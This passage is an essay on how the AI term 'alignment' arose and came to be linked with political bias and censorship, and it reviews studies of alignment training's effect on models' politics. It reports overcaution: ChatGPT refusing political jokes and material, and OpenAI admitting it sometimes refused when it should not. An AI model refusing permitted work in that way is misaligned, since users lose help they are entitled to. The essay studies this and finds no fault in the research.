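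Russell was mainly worried about what designers leave out. If an objective mentions only some of the things a machine controls, the machine will often push the others to extremes. For example, a greenhouse system that maximises tomatoes might empty the village well because its objective doesn't include water. He wanted AI researchers to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence. He added that they would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. He also wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, so he presented the problem as one for scientists more than for legislators.

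In another essay on Edge, Russell described a robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all circumstances. Each robot learns what people want so that it can help them get it, without coming to want the drink itself. Russell conceded that human values show "regional variations", and he expected the work to make moral philosophy "a key industry sector".

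Russell nevertheless resisted calling the subject ethics. In an undated set of slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he wrote, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" He compared it to containment in fusion research, which is part of building a reactor. On a slide about misuse, he warned that a machine's goals "may be aligned with those of a nefarious subgroup", a danger he treated separately from value misalignment. In this usage, "aligned" means only that the machine's goals match someone's, and the surrounding words indicate whether those goals are good.

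### MIRI's definition

On 23 December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with machines more capable than people, published a research agenda titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The agenda calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

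The word "aligned" was therefore short for a phrase that included what the system was aligned with, just as "he doesn't drink" usually means that he doesn't drink alcohol. By the agenda's definition, a superintelligence that faithfully served a tyrant's harmful purposes would not be aligned. This supports the normative view better than anything in Russell's reply, because approval is part of the word's stated meaning. But the definition was written for one document and covered only machines that did not exist.

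Only one of the six proposed research topics, value learning, was directly about which goals a machine should have. The others included decision theory, reasoning about mathematical facts that a machine has not had time to work out, and "corrigibility", meaning that a machine accepts correction from its programmers. Soares and Fallenstein thought the largest number of approachable problems lay in building an "alignable" system, one that would reliably pursue whatever goals it was given.

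The examples in the part on value learning involve values that nearly everyone shares. A machine told to cure cancer should not kidnap people for its experiments. If programmers train a machine on scenes of happy people labelled "good", it may infer that people value anything that looks happy, and fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls. The difficulty in both cases is getting an obvious value into the machine, and political opponents could work on that together.

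Soares and Fallenstein noticed the harder question of whose values to use. They wrote that an agent must learn and act on its operators' preferences, and added in a footnote, "Or of all humans, or of all sapient creatures, etc." Later they warned that operators with total control of a superintelligence would hold unprecedented power, and that designers should consider the interest of all humanity, or perhaps of all sentient life. But they left most of these philosophical questions aside, so the agenda is not entirely consistent. A machine could learn its operators' values perfectly and serve those operators at everyone else's expense, but it would hardly be aligned with human interests.

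### How the wording changed

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later found that the agenda's drafts used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. "Friendly AI" was an older name associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. A commenter on Language Log recalled that it confused people because Yudkowsky did not mean "friendly" in its ordinary sense. Bensinger also found that MIRI had used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the switch.

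That phrase is close to Christiano's later definition, since programmers can intend anything. Yet the first published document had a moral target, as its title refers to human interests. If Bensinger's account is right, people at MIRI used "aligned" for agreement with programmers before they used it to name a problem about humanity.

Bensinger gave several reasons for choosing "alignment" over "value alignment". MIRI did not want people to equate value learning with the whole problem, since a machine with excellent values might still be badly designed in other ways. He also found "value alignment" confusing because it can suggest that people and machines both have values and must bring them together. He added that "values" sounds more human than "goals" or "preferences" in ordinary speech, and that Yudkowsky had used it specifically for humanity's true preferences. None of these reasons was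 to make the subject morally neutral, but without "value", newcomers could no longer tell from the name what the target was.

The change took longer than these recollections suggest. In a July 2016 note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute still planned to call its second agenda "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". By the time it wrote up a talk from that year as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, it had changed the agenda's title to "Alignment for Advanced ML Systems".

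The contents of that second agenda fit the shorter title. Taylor and colleagues (2016) divided the work into giving a system the right objective and limiting the damage when its objective is "imperfectly aligned". For example, if a warehouse robot clears an aisle by pushing over the shelves, its owner wants such side effects prevented, whatever mistake caused them. Taylor and colleagues admitted that the division was blurry, because people also value avoiding catastrophes caused by programmers' errors.

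### Who named the problem?

Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Yudkowsky credited Russell with coining "value alignment problem" for what he considered the main part of a wider problem. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problems Problem* (2017), a political science blog post written after a conference on beneficial AI, also attributes the name to Russell. But someone who hosted an event with Russell asked him and reported that he denied coining it. The commenter on Language Log thought the AI use came from Yudkowsky or somebody in his circle, where the commenter had first seen it.

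Some of this disagreement may be about two different terms. Russell may have recommended a word he had heard elsewhere, and Shapiro and Schachter had already used "value alignment" in a title. MIRI researchers may then have shortened his phrase and broadened its meaning. If so, they would deserve credit for "AI alignment", but nobody in 2014 would deserve credit for "value alignment".

The dates don't show who influenced whom. Lanier's essay is dated 14 November, so if Russell's published reply prompted the new wording in MIRI's drafts, MIRI made the change within six days. An earlier private suggestion seems more likely and matches Bensinger's memory. Russell may also have known the 2002 paper, which is in his own field, but it was cited little, and the shared phrase is the only evidence of a connection.

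### From "value alignment" to "AI alignment"

The longer name reached mainstream machine learning through *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which offered a formal definition of the value alignment problem as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive rewards according to the human's reward function, but the robot doesn't know that function at first. The robot therefore has a reason to learn the function, and the human has a reason to teach it, perhaps by demonstrating a task differently from how she would do it alone.

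The paper's opening sentence refers to the values of "the humans in its environment", but the game has only one human. If a married couple disagree about whether the robot should throw away old letters, the definition does not determine whose reward function the game should use. The paper's mathematical account of value alignment is therefore centred on human values but does not involve politics, because the model has no second human who could disagree with the first.

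Yudkowsky adopted "AI alignment" as a name for the whole field in 2015. He disliked "control problem" because it sounded adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and its builders had to wrestle with it. Christiano, who had been writing about "AI control", recalls that Bensinger recommended "alignment" to him as a broader term. Christiano says Bensinger explained it with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the second principal-agent problem, between developers and the AI they build. The principal in that explanation is the developer, whereas MIRI's agenda had human interests in its title.

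Christiano renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" some time after 2016 and by 2018 at the latest. In April 2018 the researcher Rohin Shah started a newsletter with "alignment" in its name, and the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing the research, opened that July. The name used in these places did not include the word "values" or "interests", so people who first met the subject there could easily have taken it in either Christiano's sense or the sense of MIRI's agenda.

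Russell later moved to other names, including "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control". In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he also objected to a common interpretation of the old name, that alignment means imposing one moral code on everybody. He replied that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of values to put into machines, and he thought trying to instil "values" and "ethics" would be a dangerous folly. The coffee-making robot, for example, is supposed to learn what its owner prefers and would not start with preferences of its own.

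### Did the word come from sequence modelling?

Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, give another account of how alignment acquired its moral meaning, distinguishing four senses of the term as it applies to today's large language models. The first is a fairly technical sense in sequence modelling, which deals with ordered data such as the words of a sentence. In the second, people judge a pretrained model's outputs by ethical standards. In the third, developers use fine-tuning, or further training, to introduce outside values and suppress undesired behaviour. In the fourth, philosophers discuss alignment as a matter of human survival.

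Schwerzmann and Campolo's "anatomy" of alignment does not list the word's senses in the order they appeared, so it is not a history of a technical word gradually becoming a moral one. MIRI was writing about the danger to humanity in 2014, years before companies fine-tuned chatbots. In the same year, Bahdanau and colleagues introduced their translation network, which computes alignments between words. The last sense in the anatomy is therefore about as old as the neural version of the first, although statistical translation had used the word since at least 1993.

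To show that the AI term came from machine translation, a historian would need evidence beyond the shared word, such as a citation, a letter, or a researcher who remembered borrowing it. Lanier's essay comes close to providing this. It discusses the statistical translation that IBM researchers developed in the 1990s, in which "alignment" meant links between words, and Russell described the value alignment problem in a reply to that essay. But Lanier was writing about the translators whose work trains such programs and who aren't paid for it. Russell's reply is about utility functions and doesn't mention translation.

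Recollections of how the name was chosen also suggest that it did not come from translation. Bensinger remembers a suggestion from Russell, and Christiano remembers that people chose the word partly because it evoked pointing an AI in a direction. That meaning is much closer to the ordinary physical sense, as in the alignment of a telescope, than to a list of matching words. These memories come from people on one side of the story, and a researcher who knew both uses might have found the word familiar without thinking about why. Still, they are direct testimony about the choice, and there is no comparable evidence for translation.

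The term more likely came from economics than from translation. Shapiro and Schachter began with the principal-agent problem, and Bensinger reportedly explained the term using Bostrom's version of that problem. Hadfield-Menell's slides on the two-player game, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare value alignment with principal-agent models and cite a 2002 work by Baker on performance measures. One slide distinguishes a measure's scale from its alignment. If a call centre pays staff for each call they finish, doubling the payment changes the scale, while paying for solved problems instead aligns the measure better with what the employer wants.

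In Hadfield-Menell's comparison, human principals and agents are misaligned because people have different objectives, while a robot is misaligned mainly because it extrapolates wrongly from what it has learned. For example, a lazy employee may neglect a job he understands perfectly, but a robot that isn't lazy can still do the wrong thing in a situation its designers never considered. The comparison shows that researchers on value alignment drew on economics by about 2016, though it doesn't prove that Russell or MIRI took the word from economics in 2014.

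Schwerzmann and Campolo think alignment connects two kinds of norm: the statistical patterns a model has learned and the standards people want its behaviour to meet. For example, a model trained on job advertisements might learn that most use the feminine word for "nurse", while an employer might want it to use both the feminine and masculine forms. Alignment training would try to close that gap. They object that presenting such matters as problems of controlling a model makes people less able to form moral judgements and decide politically how to live with AI. If they are right, alignment can have political effects by making a choice look technical, wherever the word came from.

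### How late was the moral framing?

Moral language appeared early in the use of "alignment" as an AI term. Russell wrote of human values in November 2014, and MIRI put human interests in the title of its agenda a month later, about eight years before people began complaining about ChatGPT's politics. The title of the 2002 paper also included "value", although the word referred only to a user's preferences. Moral language came late only relative to machine learning's broader use of "alignment", since researchers had aligned sentences and kernels for years without reference to human values.

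Readers also saw at once that disagreement over values would be a problem. In an online discussion of Russell's reply that November, one reader objected that people's values are not aligned with one another, so no machine could be aligned with everybody. Another answered that a machine might satisfy most people reasonably well by combining their values, unless the conflicts were dramatic. A third suggested using "alignment" to interest businesses, because a trading firm would pay for proof that a self-rewriting program will keep trying to make money. He treated the question of which values an AI should have as largely separate, so readers were already using the term both in a moral sense and for keeping a program to whatever goal it had.

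By 2025, AAAI's call for papers on AI alignment, reproduced on Language Log, included the question of how people who might be affected could help shape the values to which systems align. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier left the choice between operators and humanity largely to a footnote. One commenter on the call objected that the people deploying the systems, not the systems, needed alignment.

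## How the word became linked with political bias and censorship

When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, researchers had no general-purpose assistant to align. A few years later Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, had language models capable enough to experiment on. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) argued that researchers no longer had an excuse for not tackling the problem directly. The team needed a standard for checking a chatbot's answers, so they defined an AI as "aligned" if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless".

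### Helpful, honest and harmless

A helpful assistant clearly tries to do what the user asks. An honest one gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its confidence, so it should be right 80 per cent of the time when it claims to be 80 per cent sure. A harmless one politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Harmlessness also includes a rather different requirement, that the assistant not be "offensive or discriminatory", even through subtext.

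Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help with bombs, but people disagree about which jokes and opinions are offensive. Askell and colleagues wrote that views of what is harmful vary between people and cultures, and that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment. But anyone who calls an assistant aligned by their standard is claiming, among other things, that it isn't offensive, whereas under Christiano's definition an aligned assistant could be as offensive as its operator wanted.

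In an appendix, Askell and colleagues also defined alignment more generally as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. They argued that an assistant that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group will serve that group's interests, and so is likely to be highly aligned with it. Calling an assistant helpful, honest and harmless therefore also requires saying towards whom.

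Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religious minority. He would most like a crude joke, then a mild one, then a refusal. A member of the minority would prefer the mild joke, then a refusal, then the crude joke. The two agree on only one of the three possible pairs of replies, since both prefer the mild joke to a refusal. An assistant that shares her ranking agrees with her on all three pairs and with the user on one. Counting pairs is only one way to measure overlap, and Askell and colleagues left the exact measure open, but they thought it very likely that no single AI could be maximally aligned with any two people.

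The short definition had more lasting influence than the appendix. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) again "pragmatically defined" an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and *SpecEval* (2025) quotes the company describing its Claude models in the same terms. This changed how people used the word. "Aligned" could now describe a chatbot's manners without any mention of whose standard they met.

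### Toxic text as a failure of alignment

OpenAI arrived at a similar use of the word by a different argument. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an instruction-following model and forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper notes that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concludes that such models "are not aligned with their users".

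Ouyang and colleagues counted toxic text as misalignment with users because they held that users have implicit intentions as well as explicit ones. Someone who asks for a summary of a news story implicitly wants the summary to be true and free of slurs. This is a reasonable assumption about most users, but some do want slurs. When the researchers instructed InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, presumably because it was better at following instructions.

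Ouyang and colleagues thought this obedience was perhaps their models' greatest limitation, and they left refusal training to later work. But when an assistant refuses a request, as with the rent-control leaflet, it is aligned with its developer and not with the user. So once companies trained their assistants to refuse, "aligned with their users" no longer described everything that alignment training did.

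Much of the improvement from training had nothing to do with politics. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. It did not significantly improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

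The researchers also asked, "Who are we aligning to?", some months before ChatGPT's users raised the question of whose wishes should count. Their 40 or so contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from customers, and for most of the project OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to align a system to everyone's preferences at once.

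### What ChatGPT's users could see

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of its users had never tried a language model without alignment training, so they had no way to notice that this training was why ChatGPT answered their questions instead of merely continuing the text. They could easily notice a refusal, and someone who asked for a joke about a president and got a short lecture would think about whoever wrote the rules. This is probably why refusals and a cautious tone became the public's main example of alignment, although this is an inference from how the product worked, not a survey finding.

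CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, reported that users were asking why ChatGPT declined to produce material about political figures and ideas. If OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to decline, the refusals these users complained about were cases of successful alignment with the company.

The commenter under Christiano's December 2022 post, who thought alignment had become "forcing AI to express the correct politics", also thought the change had happened so quickly that nobody noticed. The commenter asked whether anyone still cared about human extinction, or only about making sure that ChatGPT didn't oppose abortion. One comment on a specialist website can't show how common this opinion was, but it does illustrate how someone could come to hold it. Since the commenter complained about a change, they evidently remembered an earlier meaning and objected to losing it.

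### OpenAI's rules for reviewers

Most of the public complaints used words other than "alignment". According to a report on TechYes, right-wing commentators said that ChatGPT had "gone woke". OpenAI responded on 16 February 2023 with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, acknowledging that users had been sharing answers they considered politically biased or offensive, and that many of their concerns were valid. The company also admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't and sometimes failed to refuse when it should.

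OpenAI published part of its guidelines for the reviewers who rated ChatGPT's answers. In Fortune, Verne Kopytoff (2023) reported that on a subject such as racism the chatbot was supposed to present other people's viewpoints and not "judge one group as good or bad". The blogger Tim Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide*, quoted a rule that if a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the assistant should provide one "without qualifiers". Boucher thought it strange that the guidelines were dated July 2022, since ChatGPT came out that November. If the date is right, OpenAI expected political trouble before ChatGPT's release.

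The two rules are compatible because the assistant may argue for one side when a user asks, but shouldn't take a side unprompted. Under the fossil-fuel rule, an assistant should probably write a leaflet against rent control if a user asks for one. Neither rule favours a party as written, but somebody has to decide which subjects are controversial and which have a correct answer, and people with different politics will decide differently.

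OpenAI said that it instructed reviewers in its guidelines not to favour any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". If so, a left-leaning ChatGPT would be misaligned with OpenAI, because the company had tried to prevent that bias. Many critics believed the bias was intended. One online reader of the post thought that the process was probably working as designed and that OpenAI was lying about it. In that case, the same left-leaning answers would show that ChatGPT was aligned with OpenAI. The two sides could agree about what the chatbot said and still disagree about whether it was aligned, because they disagreed about what the company wanted.

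Publishing the rules gave people better grounds for judging OpenAI but did little to change what "alignment" meant. The company's passage on political bias doesn't contain the word, and the company's list of research topics mentions alignment separately from fairness and representation. Earlier in the post, though, OpenAI described improving the training process as "aligning AI systems with human values". A reader with a complaint about politics could easily have concluded that the values OpenAI had in mind were ChatGPT's opinions.

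In May 2024 OpenAI published a longer rulebook for its models, the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed rules that included taking an objective point of view, not trying to change anyone's mind, encouraging fairness and discouraging hate. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that in February 2025 OpenAI revised the rules, in the name of "intellectual freedom", so that ChatGPT could discuss more controversial subjects. The revision might improve OpenAI's reputation among people who had found ChatGPT too timid, but it doesn't change the meaning of "aligned", because a model can follow a cautious rulebook as closely as a frank one.

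The wording did become more exact. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* states that the company trains its models "to align to the principles in the Model Spec". The target is now a public document, and one of its stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. People can check a model against such a document without first agreeing that humanity shares its principles.

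### The complaint about imposed values

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a long essay in favour of building AI faster. Fortune (2023) reported that he accused "partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their views on a technology that would become "the control layer for everything in the world". He called them "thought police". He also dismissed the fear that AI would harm society by working against "human values", for example by spreading hate speech and misinformation.

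Critics who make this complaint take their vocabulary from older arguments about censorship on social media and in universities. They object that a small group decides what everyone else may read or say. A developer could respond by removing restrictions, letting users set their own, or showing that the restrictions treat both sides alike. The objection does not depend on the word "alignment", and critics could make it about a search engine.

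Some critics linked the word "alignment" with political bias and censorship. An undated guest essay in Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, discusses whether AI will ruin society and calls this "the much debated 'AI alignment' problem". It describes the problem as how to make AI support only values that benefit society, and asks, "Whose values? Ours? North Korea's? China's?" It warns against "hall monitors" who will be eager to tell people what to think. The essay may well be a response to Andreessen's essay on the website of his firm, a16z, since both discuss ruined societies and lost jobs in the same order.

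The guest essay has a separate heading for uncontrollable machines that set their own goals, and dismisses them for lack of evidence. MIRI had that danger in mind when it adopted the word "aligned" in 2014, but the essay uses "AI alignment" only to mean the policing of opinions. This is a change in the word's use, whereas Andreessen's remarks in Fortune attack certain people and their influence. A single essay can't show how many readers adopted the new use.

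### The complaint about stereotypes

Researchers who study discrimination also contributed to the association. For years they had documented stereotypes, toxic language and unequal treatment in language models, using the terms "harm", "bias" and "representation". Ouyang and colleagues cited this work for the behaviours they wanted to prevent, and took from it the two bias tests on which InstructGPT failed to improve. Once AI companies had used such tests to evaluate alignment, people who regarded the tests as progressive politics had a reason to regard alignment the same way.

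Many of these researchers were dissatisfied with alignment too, because they thought it did too little. The Anthropic researchers had themselves worried in 2022 that their techniques made models aligned only "on the surface" while harmful biases remained underneath. They found that a trained model's gender biases correlated very strongly with those of the model they had started from.

Dai makes the same criticism from outside the companies. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One named the student Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent, with demanding parents. Neither answer contained a slur or anything else a reviewer would be likely to reject. Dai argues that the training produces a chatbot that "sounds good" and may leave its stereotypes intact. Two answers are too few to show how often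 this happens, but a researcher could find out by asking the chatbots to describe hundreds of students from different backgrounds and comparing the adjectives.

Dai also asks which values the companies use "and whose", almost exactly as the Daily Maverick essay does. Her answer is more about money than party politics. She suggests that companies choose helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness because those qualities sell chatbots, and she compares collecting human feedback to running a marketing focus group. Critics like Dai and critics who fear the thought police can both call a chatbot "biased" and want opposite things done about it. Dai would presumably not be satisfied if a company removed its restrictions, since the stereotypes would remain, while the other critics might regard efforts to remove the stereotypes as more of the same interference.

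### The wording of US government texts

In July 2025 the US government took up the complaint about progressive bias. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that federal agencies deal only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommended that a government institute test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The plan used "alignment" for this possible fault in Chinese models, but called the fault American developers should avoid "bias".

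"Alignment" here has its everyday political sense of taking a side, and the context makes clear that the White House disapproved of it. The phrase also specifies what is aligned and what it is aligned with. This critical use is some evidence that the approval people hear in "our model is aligned" comes from the target they assume and not from the word.

President Trump signed an executive order on the subject the same month. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gives as one example an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures. According to the order, the model did this because its developers had trained it to put "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) ahead of accuracy. A critic could have called this a fault of alignment training, but the order never uses "align" or "alignment".

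The order sets two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that the model not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and that developers not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this disclosure requirement by sharing documents such as the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation begins. South, the imaginary company whose assistant argues for abolishing the minimum wage, could therefore comply with the rule about hidden judgements by publishing its system prompt, but its assistant would hardly be the "neutral, nonpartisan" tool that the order also demands.

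Trump's order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Researchers on discrimination use these concepts to explain what is wrong with a model, so the order treats part of their vocabulary as a source of ideological bias. But the order also gives the example of a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other races. That is a complaint about unequal treatment, which a researcher could test the same way she would test for stereotypes, by changing only the race in the request.

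The order required guidance for agencies, which Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It gives agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, which must include a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests that compare answers to paired political questions.

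| Text | Main terms for the fault or the remedy | Use of "align" or "alignment" |
|---|---|---|
| White House plan, July 2025 | "Top-down ideological bias", "objective" | Chinese models' alignment with Communist Party talking points |
| Executive order in the Federal Register, July 2025 | "Ideological biases", "social agendas", "neutral", "dogmas" | None |
| Vought's memorandum, December 2025 | "Ideological neutrality", "partisan or ideological judgments" | Models' alignment with the order's two principles |

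Vought used "align" once and "alignment" once. Both times he could have written "comply" or "compliance", as he did elsewhere in the memorandum, so this looks more like ordinary office English than a term from AI research. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* also described the memorandum without the word, as an instruction to measure "political bias". These texts may have changed what companies build and what people think of them, but they give little sign that the government had adopted "alignment" as its name for the problem.

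The word also mattered little in a dispute that followed. Writing in March on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Merve Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A company that tests its own chatbot for political bias chooses the questions and decides what counts as a neutral answer, and the agency may have little other evidence when it signs the contract.

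## Does alignment training change a model's politics?

An agency that doesn't want to rely on a vendor's own test can look at academic studies. The most direct ones ask a model the same political questions before and after alignment training. That requires access to the base model, the version that exists after pretraining, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not release theirs, so most of the before-and-after evidence comes from models that anyone can download.

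### Early evidence from polls and truthfulness data

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models. They compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, and called the degree of agreement "alignment". For a question with N ordered answers, the score is

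1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps by which answers would have to move to turn one set of responses into the other. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the public splits evenly between the first two. A model that always picks the first scores 0.83, and one that always picks the fourth scores 0.17. Santurkar and colleagues stress that the score depends on whom the model is compared with, and that a high score can be undesirable, for example if the model matches racist opinions.

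The answers of OpenAI's base model davinci matched those of very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well, with scores of 0.772 and 0.768. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored lower with both groups, at 0.661 and 0.711, and the drop was about twice as large for very conservative Americans. Scores fell partly because the trained model tended to give a single answer where people disagree. Its approval of Joe Biden, for instance, was above 99 per cent. The two models may also have differed in more than alignment training, since OpenAI's published descriptions of its products were incomplete.

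In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues looked for the part of training that might produce such a lean. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers so that developers can train it to produce high-scoring ones. They used GPT-3.5 to generate 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on human preferences, scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

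The researchers then trained their own reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts and removed the little political material they found. These models still favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The lean was strong on climate and labour unions but reversed on taxes, which counts against the conclusion that the truth itself leans left. Fulay and colleagues found that differences in writing style could not explain most of the lean, and they did not determine its cause.

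### The same model before and after

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and trained versions of three open models. Each version answered policy questions from a large survey of American voters ten times, five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. The study then placed each version's most common answers on a scale derived from the voters' answers. In 2022, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on this scale and strong Republicans about 4.2.

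On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Qwen and Falcon scored within about a point of voters who lean towards neither party, while Llama's already scored −1.73. The trained versions all scored around −2.75, close to strong Democrats. The shifts to the left were as follows.

| Model | 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
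| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found a shift in the same direction using a different method. They collected 88,110 answers from 11 models, mostly as free text, and counted how often each model agreed and disagreed with left-wing and right-wing statements. In all three open model families they tested, the base versions were near the centre and the alignment-trained versions were further left. None of the models was extreme, and GPT-4, also alignment-trained, was fairly close to the centre.

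*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Tam had the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the proposal a disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" by calling it a right. The trained model described the Medicare proposal and summarised arguments on both sides about abortion. Tam suggests that other studies may find a left lean because they make models choose between "agree" and "disagree", which prevents a balanced answer.

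Forced choice can't be the whole explanation, because Aldahoul and colleagues made the base models choose too, and the same models chose differently after training. But a model can give balanced answers when allowed to and still pick the Democratic position when forced to choose. The balanced answers matter more to someone who wants an explanation of abortion law, while the forced choices may matter more to a company that uses the model to sort thousands of comments into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Aldahoul and colleagues also had voters discuss policy with various models, and detected no persuasive effect unless they had told the model to argue for a side.

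Tam also looked inside the model, using a pattern of activity that distinguishes Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones. Across the 84 prompts, activity along this pattern varied less than a third as much after training. The pattern remained, and in earlier work, artificially strengthening it had made the trained model write partisan text. Tam therefore thinks training taught the model not to use its knowledge of partisanship but did not remove that knowledge. Her evidence comes from one fairly small model, and she derived the pattern from the trained version, so the comparison with the base version is rough.

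### Did the lean begin in pretraining?

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that alignment training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found signs of it earlier in training. They classified samples of the text used to train three open models, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the pretraining data, and 6.28 and 4.46 to 1 in the two alignment datasets they examined, though political documents made up a smaller share of the alignment data.

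Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the training data correlated strongly with the models' answers (r = 0.88), and most base models already showed the pattern. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers. An earlier study of one model, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), found no significant correlation between the model's leanings on Supreme Court cases and its alignment data. But the study found relevant documents for at most 15 of the 32 cases, so it could easily have missed a correlation.

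The two accounts are compatible if models pick up a mild lean in pretraining and alignment training strengthens it. The studies behind them also used different questions, since Ceron and colleagues took theirs from European voting guides. The results from Ceron and colleagues suggest another explanation for the truthfulness experiment. Fulay and colleagues built their reward models on the Pythia family, whose pretraining text had 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The reward models' lean may have come from that text instead of from facts about the world.

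### Wording and the choice of a midpoint

Small changes to a question can reverse a result. A base version of Llama 2 gave moderately left-wing answers when Faulborn and colleagues asked it to "give your opinion" on statements, but strongly right-wing answers when they asked it to "please respond". GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and that government should do more to provide for everyone. A questionnaire containing only one of these statements would be misleading. Faulborn and colleagues also found that the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, exaggerated the political lean of some models compared with questions from an established academic survey.

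Trained models usually answer more consistently than base models. Aldahoul and colleagues tried five other wordings and found that most models' answers stayed broadly similar, although several models refused to take positions when asked to answer "as an LLM". They dropped a fourth pair of models from their before-and-after comparison because the base version always chose whichever answer came first.

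That failure shows why a base model's position near the centre is hard to interpret. A model that ignores the content of the questions will agree with both sides about equally often and look moderate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the answer formats to expose such models, and warns that a score near the centre mainly indicates a weak political signal. The larger trained models leaned towards the libertarian left. Training may therefore make a model's answers more consistent as well as shift its political position, and Aldahoul and colleagues found that their trained models were more consistent than the base versions.

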